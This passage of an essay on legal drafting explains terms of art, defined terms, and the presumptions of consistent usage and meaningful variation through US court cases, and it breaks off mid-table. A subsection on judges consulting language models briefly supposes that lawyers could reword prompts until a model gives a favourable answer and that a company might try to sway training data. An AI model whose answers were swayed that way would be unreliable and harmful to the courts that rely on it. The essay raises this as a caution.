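Stanmore Cooper, a pilot, hid his HIV status from the Federal Aviation Administration and lost his certificate. Several government agencies had shared his records unlawfully, and he sued them under the Privacy Act of 1974, which makes the government liable for "actual damages" when it breaks the Act intentionally or wilfully. He claimed damages for humiliation and mental anguish, but not for financial loss. His lawyers argued that "actual" should have its ordinary meaning, as given in general dictionaries.

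In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled against Cooper by five votes to three. The majority treated "actual damages" as a term of art, but found that its meaning varied from one statute to another. Courts had awarded "actual damages" for distress in housing and credit-reporting cases, but limited them to economic loss under copyright and securities law. The majority therefore looked to defamation law, the closest parallel to the Privacy Act, which separates "general damages" for hurt feelings and loss of reputation from "special damages" for proven financial loss. Congress had declined to authorise general damages under the Act and asked a commission to study them. The majority inferred that "actual damages" in the Act meant special damages, and so covered only proven financial loss.

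The majority did not call the other reading inconceivable. The deciding factor was a separate rule that people can sue the federal government only as far as Congress has unmistakably allowed, so a narrow reading had only to be plausible. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, thought the majority relied too heavily on this rule. The leading law dictionary of the time gave "actual damages" as a synonym for "compensatory damages", and the Court had equated the two more than a century earlier. She also pointed out that distress is the main and often the only harm from an invasion of privacy.

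Both sides in *Cooper* were arguing about a technical meaning, so recognising a term of art does not always settle what it means. A leaflet promising "compensation for the harm you actually suffered" would be easy to read but would mislead someone in Cooper's position.

Helaman Hansen took money from hundreds of noncitizens by falsely promising that an adult adoption would make them American citizens. Prosecutors charged him with, among other crimes, violating a statute that makes it an offence to "encourage or induce" a noncitizen to enter or live in the country unlawfully. He argued that the statute was so broad that it violated the constitutional protection of free speech. SCOTUSblog reported that the government conceded the statute would be unconstitutional if those words had their ordinary meaning.

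In *United States v. Hansen*, the Supreme Court (2023) noted that in ordinary speech "induce" means to lead on, influence or persuade. On that reading, a law against encouraging or inducing noncitizens to enter or live in the country illegally might reach a relative who says "please stay". But a seven-justice majority held that Congress had used both verbs as terms of art for solicitation and facilitation, the crimes of asking someone to commit an offence and helping them do it. It relied on the presumption from *Morissette* that Congress adopts the established meaning of legal terms it borrows, and pointed out that every state's criminal laws use the words this way. The digital rights group EFF concluded that the statute no longer threatens a lawyer who tells noncitizens their rights, or a family member who wants a relative to stay.

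Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, dissented. Congress had removed "assist" and "solicit" from an earlier version of the statute, which listed them beside "encourage" and "induce". Jackson took this as a sign that Congress was no longer concerned only with those traditional crimes. She argued that the majority had rewritten a statute it should have struck down, and that people who read the statute's actual words might still be afraid to speak.

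The majority's reading does not remove that last worry, about fair notice, because the statute's words still sound far broader than the crime. A plain rewording such as "intentionally asks or helps someone to break immigration law" would be closer to the legal effect than the original, so replacing a term of art that looks like everyday language can also make a text more accurate.

In *Medical Marijuana, Inc. v. Horn* (2025), the Supreme Court chose ordinary meaning over technical meaning. Douglas Horn, a truck driver with chronic pain, took a cannabis extract that its sellers advertised as free of THC, the compound that makes marijuana intoxicating. He failed a random drug test, refused to join a substance-abuse programme and lost his job. He sued under the federal racketeering statute (RICO), which lets a person "injured in his business or property" by racketeering recover three times his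 losses. The statute gives no remedy for a personal injury, and the sellers argued that swallowing THC was a personal injury.

The defendants' argument depended on the word "injured". In the law of civil wrongs, an injury can mean the invasion of a legal right, rather than the losses that follow. In that sense, Horn's only injury was to his body, and losing his job was a consequence of it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for five justices, held that "injured" simply means "harmed". She gave the example of a gas station owner beaten in a robbery. He cannot sue under the statute for his pain, but he can sue for the loss of his business if his injuries force him to close.

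The law dictionary the sellers relied on gave the technical sense under "injury" but only the everyday sense under "injured". Barrett thought the sellers could hardly rely on a term of art that the statute did not contain. She also found that the Court's earlier racketeering cases had used "injury" and "harm" interchangeably, and that the sellers could not explain which body of law would decide whose rights had been invaded.

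Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in a dissent that Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito joined, replied that Congress had copied the phrase from the antitrust laws, where a 1922 decision had held that "injury implies violation of a legal right". He gave the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian. The blow is the injury, and the lost wages and medical bills are damages that result from it. He warned that if the bills count as separate injuries, many ordinary accident claims could become federal racketeering suits. Barrett answered that a claimant still has to prove a pattern of crimes and a direct link to the loss, and Horn's lawyers conceded that this would be hard.

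Both opinions cited *Hansen*, Barrett's for the rule that context decides between an ordinary and a specialised meaning, and Kavanaugh's for the rule that a term Congress takes from the common law keeps its common-law meaning (its "old soil"). An experienced drafter who had read all these precedents in 2024 might still not have known what "injured" meant in the racketeering statute.

### Everyday words with a legal sense

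The sellers in *Horn* treated "damages" as another word for "damage", or harm, but "damages" usually means the money that a court awards for harm. Replacing "damages" with "harm" in a clause about recovering three times the damages would make the clause nonsensical.

Ordinary words with technical legal meanings are riskier for an editor than Latin phrases such as "ab initio", because the ordinary words don't look as if they need translating. In contract law, for example, "consideration" is what each side gives or promises in exchange for the other side's promise. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a promise without consideration is usually unenforceable. Replacing the word with "payment" would be wrong, because a promise to repair a roof or to drop a lawsuit can be consideration too.

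To "execute" a will is to sign it with the formalities that the law requires, which usually include witnesses. "Sign" leaves out the witnesses, and "carry out" describes what the executor does after the death. An "instrument" is a document that creates or transfers rights, such as a deed, a will or a cheque. "Document" is broader, since it also covers a shop receipt. "Discharge" has a sense in bankruptcy that is not on Write Limited's list. A discharge frees debtors from personal liability for debts that they have not paid, so replacing the word with "pay off" would wrongly imply that they had paid.

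"Residence" and "domicile" are harder, because both seem to mean "home". A person's residence is where she lives. Her domicile is the place the law treats as her permanent home, and under the common law she can have several residences but only one domicile at a time. A student from Ohio who rents a room near her university in Michigan has a residence there, but her domicile stays in Ohio unless she decides to make Michigan her home. If she dies without a will, the law of her domicile generally decides who inherits her savings. A clause about people "living in Michigan" probably includes her, but changing "living" to "domiciled" would exclude her.

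The right replacement for "residence" depends on the statute, so an editor cannot assume that the word always has a looser sense than "domicile." American courts have often read "residence" to mean domicile, for instance in statutes about voting and divorce, while tax rules may count the days a person spends in a place.

### Measuring ordinary meaning

The justices in *Nix* relied on their own experience of dinner to decide what a word ordinarily meant. Scholars have since studied whether judges' sense of ordinary meaning matches other people's, often using an example from a 1958 essay by the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly bans cars, but it is less clear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful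 ones, where a judge has to consider more than the word. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that even the core was settled. He asked whether the rule would keep out a working army truck that local people wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial.

A judge's own intuition is the simplest evidence about a word, but people tend to overestimate how many others share their reading. Dictionaries seem more objective, but a judge can choose which dictionary and which definition to use. In *Judging Ordinary Meaning* (2018), Thomas Lee, then a justice of the Utah Supreme Court, and the lawyer Stephen Mouritsen proposed searching corpora, large databases of written language. A judge can list the words that most often appear near "vehicle", then read a sample of sentences that contain it. In their searches, the nearby words mostly related to cars, and neither "airplane" nor "bicycle"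 was among them.

Tobia, a law professor at Georgetown University, tested both tools, dictionaries and corpora. In the first experiment, 206 people classified ten things, including a car and a bicycle. One group used their own understanding to decide whether each was a vehicle. The others saw either a dictionary definition of "vehicle" or a set of corpus results for it, with "ailac", an invented word, in its place, and decided whether each thing was an ailac. This was meant to keep them from relying on what they already knew about vehicles.

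The dictionary group's answers were fairly close to the first group's, but the corpus group was much more restrictive. Only about half of the corpus group counted a bus as a vehicle, and most left out bicycles, aeroplanes and golf carts, which most of the first group had included. A second experiment suggested why. Tobia asked people how far they agreed that each thing was "prototypically" a vehicle and that it was "technically" one. The corpus answers had a correlation of 0.93 with the first rating, and the dictionary answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the second. A corpus mainly shows what people write about most, and that rarely includes golf carts.

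For the third experiment, Tobia recruited 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 members of the public, and extended the list to 25 things, including a canoe, crutches, a zip line and Fuller's truck. The three groups gave very similar answers, so legal training seems to make little difference to how people understand an everyday word. People also disagreed within each group, splitting about evenly on whether a canoe is a vehicle.

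The dictionary now did worse because its definition, "a means of carrying or transporting something", fits many things. Most of the judges who used it classed a baby carrier worn on the shoulder as a vehicle. About 32 per cent of them included crutches, compared with 8 per cent of the judges who relied on their own understanding.

To compare the tools, Tobia calculated an error rate. For each thing, *p* is the share of people without a tool who call it a vehicle, and *m* is the share of people using the tool who do. If *p* is above a cut-off *t*, such as 50 per cent, the thing counts as a vehicle and the error is 1 − *m*. Otherwise the error is *m*. All the judges without a tool called a bus a vehicle, but only 68 per cent of those using the corpus did, so the error for a bus was 32 per cent. The table gives averages over all the things on the list. The last two rows come from a fourth experiment,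 in which 2,835 people judged ten words, including "weapon", "labor" and "furniture".

| | Cut-off 50% | Cut-off 75% | Cut-off 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, corpus, "vehicle" | 30.3% | 22.8% | 20.5% |
| Judges, dictionary, "vehicle" | 29.9% | 43.3% | 50.8% |
| Public, corpus, ten words | 41.9% | 39.1% | 39.5% |
| Public, full dictionary entry, ten words | 34.2% | 36.4% | 41.3% |

As the cut-off rises, fewer things count as vehicles, which favours the narrow tool over the broad one. On the hardest items, sometimes 80 to 100 per cent of the people using a tool got the answer wrong.

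These figures measure what happens when someone relies on the tool alone. They do not show that courts decide a third of their cases wrongly, because a judge with a dictionary also knows English and can read the rest of the statute. Lee and Mouritsen answered their critics in *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021), defending corpus searches as easier to check than a judge's intuition and questioning how much a survey about words can show about the meaning of a legal provision in its context. Their point about context is fair, and Tobia himself suggests that a ban on "any and all vehicles" may reach bicycles, while a ban on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" may not. But context does not explain why so many people given corpus results failed to recognise a bus as a vehicle.

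A dictionary definition can be too broad to show an editor whether a synonym will change what a legal text covers. Two words can share a definition as broad as "a means of carrying or transporting something" even though most of the things people would argue about in court fall under only one of them.

All of this assumes that the public expects legal texts to use words in their everyday sense. Tobia, Brian Slocum and Victoria Nourse tested that assumption in five studies with 4,365 participants, reported in *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (2023). They found that ordinary people pay attention to the kind of text they are reading, and regularly take terms in a law to have technical legal meanings.

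The argument from democratic authority holds that judges should read a statute as the public would. If the public expects some of the statute's words to be technical, that argument sometimes favors the technical meaning. The public's expectation does less to ensure fair notice, because a reader may guess that "consideration" means something special in a contract without knowing what. She still knows enough to ask a lawyer, but if the contract said "payment" instead, she would have no reason to ask.

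### Asking a language model

Surveys are slow and expensive, so some judges have looked for a quicker way to find a word's ordinary meaning. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), an Eleventh Circuit case, a landscaper sued his insurer for refusing to defend him after a girl was hurt on an in-ground trampoline he had installed. The insurer argued that the work was not "landscaping". The court decided for the insurer on another ground, but Judge Kevin Newsom wrote separately to describe how he had asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the word. Its broad definition covered altering a yard for looks or for practical use, with planting, paths, fences and water features as examples.

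*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) summarises Newsom's arguments for and against judges consulting language models about ordinary meaning. In favour, he argues that the models learn from enormous amounts of everyday writing, can use context to tell one sense of "bat" from another, and are available to anyone. A judge can also publish the exact question and answer, whereas judges seldom explain why they chose one dictionary definition over the others.

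Language models sometimes produce false information, and their training data includes little from people whose speech rarely reaches the internet. When Newsom asked about "toboggan", ChatGPT described only the sled, although in some regions the word also means a knitted cap. Lawyers could keep rewording a question until they got an answer that helped their case. A company expecting a lawsuit might even try to influence the training data, though the amount of data makes this difficult. Newsom suggested comparing several models and warned against letting them replace human judgment.

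He tried the comparison himself later in 2024, in a case about whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier. He put the same question to three models ten times each. The answers varied in wording but were much the same in substance.

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi found that models' legal interpretations were highly sensitive to the phrasing of the prompt, the choice of model and the method of extracting an answer. He also found that the extra training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant can move its answers away from actual patterns of language use. This weakens the argument that a model reflects ordinary writing because it was trained on it. In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Purushothama and colleagues found that changing the format of a question could reverse a model's conclusion, and that models' answers correlated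 only weakly to moderately with human judgments.

The 30 answers Newsom got from models agreed partly because he asked the same question every time. To test whether a model's answer is robust, a judge should reword the question and reverse it, as an opposing lawyer would.

Both studies tested older models, and newer ones may well be more consistent. But a consistent model can still disagree with the public. People split about evenly over the canoe, so a model that answers "yes" every time would be consistent but would hide that about half of them disagree. A judge could ask the model to estimate the split instead, but the only way to check the estimate is to run the survey.

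## Defined terms, and why courts read a change of word as a change of meaning

Surveys, dictionaries and language models can help show what a word ordinarily means. They do not help when the author has given the word a special meaning, or when a judge compares it with a different word used a few lines earlier. In either case, replacing the word with even a perfect everyday synonym can change the legal effect.

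### How a definition displaces ordinary meaning

Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, reported suspected violations of securities law to senior managers, and the company fired him shortly afterwards. In everyday English he was a whistleblower. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial regulation statute that forbids employers to retaliate against whistleblowers.

But the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information about a securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator. Somers had told only his own company, so in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court unanimously held that he could not use the Act. *Supreme Court Limits Definition of Whistleblower* (2018), a client note from the law firm Buckley Sandler, quotes the principle that judges must follow an explicit definition "even if it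 varies from a term's ordinary meaning".

Somers had a reasonable argument, because Dodd-Frank protects whistleblowers who make disclosures required or protected by an older statute, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report internally. But the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reports that the Court found "an unequivocal answer" in the definition. The justices also thought this result suited the provision's purpose of encouraging people to go to the SEC.

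Suppose an editor had replaced "whistleblower" in the retaliation provision, and only there, with "employee who reports wrongdoing", which is roughly what the word means in conversation. The definition applies only to the word "whistleblower", so it would no longer have limited the provision, and Somers could have sued.

A drafter can choose almost any word as a defined term, but every later use depends on the definition, so replacing one with a synonym leaves a word the definition doesn't cover. Lawyers usually capitalize defined terms in contracts. American statutes usually don't mark them, so an editor has to look for definitions before changing anything, and these are sometimes in a different statute.

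"Means" normally introduces a complete definition, while courts often read "includes" as introducing a list that leaves room for other things, as Martínez (2025) notes in *Traditional and Computational Canons*. An editor who treats the two verbs as synonyms can change whether a definition covers things it doesn't list.

Following a statute's own definitions suits the way legislative staff work. *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, by Bressman and Gluck, reports a survey of 137 congressional staff who draft legislation. More than half said they rarely or never used dictionaries when drafting. The survey did not ask directly about definition sections, but 46 of the staff mentioned them.

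Courts occasionally depart from a definition. The Clean Air Act defines "air pollutant" broadly enough to cover greenhouse gases, but in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court read the term more narrowly in the Act's permit rules because the full definition would have required millions of small sources to get permits. The Court distinguished such precedents in Somers's case, where following the definition caused no comparable clash with the rest of the statute.

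The ordinary meaning of a defined word can also have some influence on how a court reads the definition. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman spread irritant chemicals on the door handle of her husband's lover, and prosecutors charged her under a very broad statutory definition of "chemical weapon". The Court held that the statute did not cover her, partly because people would not ordinarily associate what she did with chemical warfare. These decisions are exceptions, and someone choosing a replacement word cannot expect a court to make another exception.

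### One stray synonym in a contract

Suppose a dairy hires machines and crates from a leasing company, and the contract includes these clauses:

1. "Equipment" means the bottling machine, the labelling machine and the 400 steel crates listed in the Schedule.
2. The Dairy shall insure the Equipment.
3. The Owner shall repair the Equipment at its own expense.
4. The Dairy shall return the Equipment on 31 December.

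An editor finds the repetition clumsy and changes clause 3 to "The Owner shall repair the machinery at its own expense." During the year the labelling machine jams and a forklift bends 50 of the crates. The dairy's own conveyor, which feeds the hired bottling machine, also breaks. The original clause required the leasing company to repair the labelling machine and the crates, but not the conveyor.

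A court could read the new clause in at least three ways:

| Reading of "machinery" | Labelling machine | Crates | Dairy's own conveyor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip for "Equipment" | Owner repairs | Owner repairs | Owner need not repair |
| The machines among the Equipment | Owner repairs | Owner need not repair | Owner need not repair |
| All machinery at the dairy | Owner repairs | Owner need not repair | Owner repairs |

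The dairy would like to combine the first and last readings, so that the owner would repair everything, but "machinery" cannot easily mean both. The last reading gives the word its ordinary meaning, but it is commercially odd, since few leasing companies would agree to maintain machines they do not own.

The main dispute is over the crates. The dairy can argue that "machinery" is a slip, because the contract treats the crates like the machines everywhere else. The leasing company can argue that the parties must have chosen a different word for a reason, and that an owner might well refuse to repair crates because they are cheap and easily damaged. The leasing company's argument is plausible even though the editor never thought about crates.

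If the dairy has good evidence, such as an earlier draft, that both sides meant "Equipment", a court may correct the document. Otherwise, a court might resolve the doubt against whoever drafted the contract, as the Michigan judges did when they let Sharen Wellman recover for her motorcycle accident. The outcome could then depend on which side employed the editor.

### Two presumptions about repeated and changed words

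The leasing company's argument relies on the presumption of meaningful variation, under which a different word in the same text has a different meaning. Under the related presumption of consistent usage, the same word has the same meaning throughout. Both are canons, which are rules of thumb that courts use to interpret contracts and wills as well as statutes.

The Supreme Court applied the principle of consistent usage in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012). The relatives of Azzam Rahim, an American who died in the custody of Palestinian intelligence officers, sued under a statute that makes an "individual" liable for torture. The Court held that they could not sue an organisation, partly because the same sentence used "individual" for the victim, and only a human being can suffer torture. In everyday English, "person" would be a natural synonym, but Martínez points out that courts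 read "person" in a contract to include corporations even without a definition.

The leading case on changes of wording is *Russello v. United States* (1983). Russello belonged to an arson ring in Florida and collected about $340,000 in insurance after a fire in his building. The federal racketeering statute required him to forfeit "any interest" he had acquired through the crimes. He argued that the phrase covered only an interest in a criminal enterprise, which would have let him keep the money.

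The next subsection mentioned an interest in an enterprise, but the one that applied to Russello did not. The Supreme Court presumed that when Congress puts particular words in one section and leaves them out of another, it does so on purpose, and Russello lost the money. The Court also had more direct evidence, since an earlier draft of the bill had contained the limit he wanted and Congress had removed it.

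A writer defeats the presumption of consistent usage by using one word in two senses, and the presumption of meaningful variation by using two words in one sense. Good prose writers constantly use two words in one sense. Many people learn at school to avoid repeating a word, a habit that the English usage writer H. W. Fowler mocked as "elegant variation". An editor who does this in a legal text can lead a court to look for a distinction that nobody intended.

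### The air marshal and the word "law"

Robert MacLean guarded passenger flights against hijackers as a federal air marshal. In July 2003 his employer, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), briefed its marshals on a hijacking plot. A few days later the agency cancelled all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. A supervisor told MacLean that the aim was to save money on hotels.

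MacLean thought the cancellations were dangerous and illegal. He complained to the supervisor and to the department's inspector general without success, then told a reporter. Members of Congress objected, and the TSA put the marshals back on the flights within 24 hours of the story. The agency later learned that MacLean was the source and fired him in 2006.

Federal law protects employees who disclose "any violation of any law, rule, or regulation", unless the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law". A TSA regulation, a binding rule made under authority from Congress, prohibited MacLean's disclosure. The question was whether a regulation counts as "law".

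In everyday English, "law" includes regulations, so a driver who ignores a speed limit set by regulation has broken the law. Lawyers normally use the word the same way, and an earlier Supreme Court decision had held that "law" generally includes regulations with legal force unless there is a clear showing that Congress meant otherwise.

Chief Justice Roberts (2015), in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean*, found that clear showing in the change of wording. Congress had used "law, rule, or regulation" nine times in the section, and both that phrase and "law" alone in a single sentence. Citing *Russello*, he inferred that "law" alone left out rules and regulations. In a 1990 case about similar wording, the Court had said that the two expressions could not mean the same "unless we abandon all pretense at precise communication".

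The government offered two readings that would have given the expressions different meanings and still defeated MacLean. It first suggested that "law" covered regulations with legal force but not agencies' informal rules. Roberts replied that this would be a very obscure way to draw the distinction, and that Congress had drawn it openly in other statutes of the time. The government then suggested that "law" covered at least regulations that Congress had expressly ordered an agency to make, but it could not find a single dictionary, statute or case that used the word that way.

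Roberts did not rely on the presumption alone. The statute had a separate exception for secrecy that the President had ordered, which suggested that "law" in the neighbouring exception meant acts of Congress, an equally high authority. If regulations counted as law, an agency could also silence its whistleblowers by writing a regulation against them. *Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon, 2023) distinguishes textualists, who mostly confine themselves to a statute's words, from purposivists, who give priority to its aims. Roberts's opinion gave both groups a reason to agree with him.

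SCOTUSblog's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* records the vote as seven to two, but the dissenters agreed that a regulation was not "law" here. They dissented over whether the statute that told the TSA to make the regulations itself prohibited the disclosure. So every justice read "law" more narrowly than people do in conversation, and more narrowly than lawyers usually do. They took that meaning from the phrase beside the word, so an editor relying only on a dictionary would have missed it.

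### Whether drafters vary words on purpose

The usual justification for these presumptions is that legislators choose their words carefully. Bressman and Gluck's survey supports the view that drafters aim to do this. More than 93 per cent of the staff said the goal was for a term to have one meaning throughout a statute, and about 96 per cent said so for a term within a single section.

Consistency is harder to achieve. Staff described congressional committees as "islands" that seldom communicate while writing different parts of the same statute. About three-quarters of the staff thought omnibus bills, which cover many subjects, were less likely to be internally consistent than single-subject bills. Only 9 per cent said drafters often or always intend a term to have the same meaning in unrelated statutes.

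The evidence is worse for the idea that extra or different words always have a purpose. Staff said they sometimes repeat themselves to make sure a statute covers everything, or because a senator or lobbyist wants a particular word. One statute covered "medical service providers", but the drafters had to add "hospitals" to satisfy interested groups. Judges who assume that every word adds something could conclude that "medical service providers" does not include hospitals. They would then exclude hospitals from any section that mentioned only "medical service providers", which is the opposite of what the drafters wanted.

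These answers come from staff describing their own work, and they do not show how often a change of word in a statute was accidental. They suggest that the inference should be much stronger within a sentence, as in MacLean's case, than between distant parts of a long bill. Shobe (2014), who also interviewed congressional staff, argues that drafting practice has changed so much that judges should consider when Congress wrote a statute.

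Defenders of the presumptions argue that, whatever past drafters were thinking, drafters who know that judges will treat a new word as a new meaning have a reason to be consistent. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* quotes the Supreme Court's wish for Congress to "legislate against a background of clear interpretive rules". This is a good argument where one person controls the text. But most of the inconsistency the staff described came from how Congress divides up its work, and a stricter rule in court would not make its committees share drafts.

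The premise that a drafter uses words consistently fits a contract written entirely by one lawyer better than it fits an omnibus bill. But many contracts combine clauses from old agreements and standard forms, so a change of word may show only that two clauses came from different places.

### When judges set the presumptions aside

Courts accept many of these points and treat both presumptions as rebuttable. In *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), a man claimed that his former employer had given him a bad reference because he had accused it of discrimination. The statute protected "employees" from such retaliation. The Supreme Court noted that the word could only mean current staff in some sections but plainly included former staff in others, such as one on reinstatement. It therefore did not give the word a single meaning throughout the statute, and held that the protection covered former employees.

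In *City of Columbus v. Ours Garage* (2002), tow-truck operators challenged a city's safety rules. A federal statute preserved the safety powers of "a State", while neighbouring provisions mentioned states and their "political subdivisions", which include cities. The operators argued that Congress had left out political subdivisions deliberately. The Court disagreed, observing that the *Russello* presumption weakens with every other difference between the provisions. An omission suggests a deliberate choice when two clauses otherwise match, but less so when they differ throughout, because they may have had different drafters.

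In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), a drug offender argued that "and" in a sentencing statute must have its usual joining sense because Congress had used "or" elsewhere. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, replied that the presumptions mainly concern weighty and distinctive terms that drafters are likely to keep track of, and that "and" is not one of them. So alternating between "begin" and "start" in a contract is unlikely to matter much, but alternating between "Equipment" and "machinery" could.

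In North Carolina's motorcycle cases, the judges in the Winston-Salem case relied on the insurer's change of word, but those in the 1983 case did not treat a change of word as a change of meaning.

### What ordinary readers do

If the presumptions reflected how people normally read, judges could defend them even if drafters ignored them. No one has yet shown that they do. *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2022) reports a survey that tested more than a dozen canons on 4,500 people in the United States and a group of law students. It found that people follow many of the canons without being taught to. For example, people tend to assume that "other beverages" after a list of spirits means other alcoholic drinks. But the survey did not test the presumptions of consistent usage or meaningful variation.

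The closest canon they did test is *expressio unius*, which holds that naming some things excludes others. Participants read a rule that no one may enter restaurants "with dogs or cats" and decided whether it also kept out Jim and his pet rabbit. Under the canon, the rabbit is allowed. Participants tended to reject the canon and were willing to extend a rule to things it did not mention.

This seems to weaken the argument that won MacLean's case, which also relied on what Congress had left out. But the comparison is imperfect, because the restaurant rule contained no second, longer phrase to contrast with "dogs or cats". Tobia and colleagues suggest that such a contrast could matter. People usually take "rocket" in a rule to include several rockets, but if one section dealt with firing a rocket and another with firing rockets, the difference would be strong evidence against that reading.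 Tobia and colleagues also doubt that ordinary readers know enough law to compare related provisions the way courts often do.

Chen (2025), in *Do Linguistic Canons Matter?*, tested in an experiment whether canons can change how people read ambiguous text, using over 1,500 everyday English speakers. *Expressio unius* had an effect. This is compatible with the earlier result if people seldom think of the canon themselves but find it persuasive when they meet it. Chen suggests that canons are useful mainly because they prompt readers to consider possibilities that were not obvious at first. Chen did not test the two presumptions either.

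Martínez asked 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 non-lawyers about the words at issue in 180 real cases where a judge had preferred one canon to another. About three-quarters of the participants tended to agree on a reading, and the court had chosen that reading in four cases out of five. This is evidence against the old complaint that judges use canons merely to justify decisions they have made on other grounds. But the study covers canons as a group, so it does not show that readers treat a change of word as a change of meaning.

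A lay reader of the dairy's contract might therefore assume that "machinery" was another name for the Equipment, while a lawyer would look for a difference in meaning. Changing a word to make the contract more pleasant to read gives the lawyer grounds to argue that the meaning changed too.

### Replacing a word everywhere

Replacing a defined term with a synonym, however close, fails if the definition keeps the old word. If the editor had changed "Equipment" to "Machinery" in all four clauses of the dairy's contract, including the definition, nobody's duties would have changed. The leasing company would still have to repair the crates, though a reader might not expect "Machinery" to include them.

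This solution works only when the definition is in the same document. Suppose a company handbook promises to pay the legal costs of any "whistleblower", and a clause gives that word its Dodd-Frank meaning. If an editor replaces "whistleblower" with "employee who reports wrongdoing" everywhere, including in that clause, the handbook is consistent, but Dodd-Frank doesn't define the new phrase, and the editor can't change the statute. Someone in Somers's position, whom the original excluded, could now argue that the company has promised to pay his costs.

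Replacing an undefined word in some places but not others creates a different problem, because a judge may read the two words as having different meanings. Replacing the word everywhere avoids this problem, but the text's meaning still changes if the new word covers more or fewer things than the old one, as with "vehicle" in the Wyble family's policy. Some legislatures tell courts to ignore purely stylistic changes, but a private contract has no such protection unless the parties write it in.

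A uniform replacement can even do harm if the new word already appears in the text with a different meaning. Suppose an editor had shortened "law, rule, or regulation" to "law" throughout the whistleblower statute. Most readers would notice no change, but Roberts would have lost the contrast on which he mainly relied. The usual rule that "law" includes binding regulations would then have favored the government, and MacLean might well have lost his case. Before replacing a word, an editor should therefore search the text for the new word as well as the old one.

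## Rewriting legal texts without changing the law

Between 1991 and 2024, expert drafters rewrote the five sets of rules that govern procedure and evidence in the United States federal courts. They were told to make the rules clearer without changing their meaning, and they spent years checking their work. Even so, the rulemakers had to restore "shall" in the rule on summary judgment because they could not agree on a substitute that preserved the rule's meaning.

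### The restyling projects

Kimble (2025), a law professor who became the project's style consultant in 2000, describes the work in *Redrafting All the Federal Court Rules*. Different drafters had amended the old rules for decades without a shared style. The Civil Rules, which govern lawsuits other than prosecutions, used "for cause shown", "upon cause shown", "for good cause" and "for good cause shown". Courts presume that a change of word signals a change of meaning, so a reader had to wonder whether "good cause" was harder to show than "cause". The project's drafters could not always tell whether such a difference was only stylistic.

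Judge Robert Keeton started the work of rewriting the federal court rules in 1991 as chair of the Standing Committee, which supervises them. The rewritten Appellate Rules took effect in 1998, the Criminal Rules in 2002, the Civil Rules in 2007, the Evidence Rules in 2011 and the Bankruptcy Rules in 2024.

Each set of rules went through much the same checks. The style consultants wrote a first draft. A law professor who specialised in the subject, known as the reporter, wrote a detailed memorandum on changes that might affect substance. Kimble remembers memoranda of 30 to 40 pages on just the first seven Civil Rules. The consultants then revised the draft, and a style subcommittee reviewed it, followed by the advisory committee for that set of rules and the Standing Committee. After publication, the reporter went through the public's comments, and the advisory and Standing Committees considered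 the text again. The text then went to the federal judges' governing body, the Supreme Court and Congress.

If a change was purely stylistic, the committees adopted the consultants' version even if members disliked it. But if even a small minority thought that the change altered the law, the minority usually won. Deferring to the minority suits the task because one member may spot a counterexample that the rest have missed.

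The drafters also left some wording alone. They could not alter terms defined by statute, such as "equity security holder" in bankruptcy law. They kept what they called "sacred phrases", which are not quite terms of art but are so familiar to lawyers that new wording would unsettle them. One is "subsequent remedial measures", the Evidence Rules' name for repairs and other precautions taken after an accident. The same word can be safe to replace in another phrase. In the Civil Rules, the drafters changed "subsequently incurred" to "later incurred", according to Kimble (2008), in *Lessons in Drafting from the New Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. The committee also generally preferred "on the record" to "of record" but kept "attorney of record", according to its chart of recurring wordings, *Civil Rules Style Project Global Drafting Issues*.

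The committee also kept ambiguities that it could not resolve. Rule 59 lets a judge order a new trial for any reason for which courts have "heretofore" granted one. The committee could not decide whether this meant before the 1930s, when the original drafters wrote the rule, or before the day a judge applies it. So it kept "heretofore", although it removed every other "here-", "there-" and "where-" word of that kind from the Civil Rules.

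Cooper (2004), the reporter for the Civil Rules, wrote in *Restyling the Civil Rules* that "No two words are precise synonyms". The old rules required a defendant's denial to "fairly meet" the substance of an accusation, and the restyled rules require it to "fairly respond" to that substance. "Meet" suggests a head-on answer, and Cooper thought the softer "respond" might slowly weaken the requirement.

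The drafters also had to decide what an old rule meant. Cooper's guideline was that a rewritten rule could state what the old one had come to mean in practice. For example, an old rule provided that a written question to the other side was "not necessarily objectionable" merely because it asked for an opinion. Courts and lawyers ignored "necessarily", so the drafters proposed to delete it. The deletion should not change the rule's legal effect.

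### Almost 500 uses of "shall"

The drafters of the old rules had used "shall" in several ways, not only to give commands. Bryan Garner, the project's first style consultant, thought lawyers had misused the word for so long that it was best to stop using it. In *Must, Should, Shall* (2010), Gensler, a law professor who had served on the Civil Rules committee since 2005, explains that Garner's drafting guidelines for the committees assigned "must" to requirements, "may" to permission or discretion, and "should" to directions that fall short of a strict requirement.

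The committee debated the word for more than an hour in October 2003. Cooper's summary of the discussion was that "shall" had become a word of "soft command", which sounds imperative but often leaves a judge some leeway. Replacing it meant deciding, rule by rule, how much leeway there was. Kimble counted almost 500 uses in the old Civil Rules and what became of them:

| Replacement | Approximate number | Old wording | New wording |
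|---|---|---|---|
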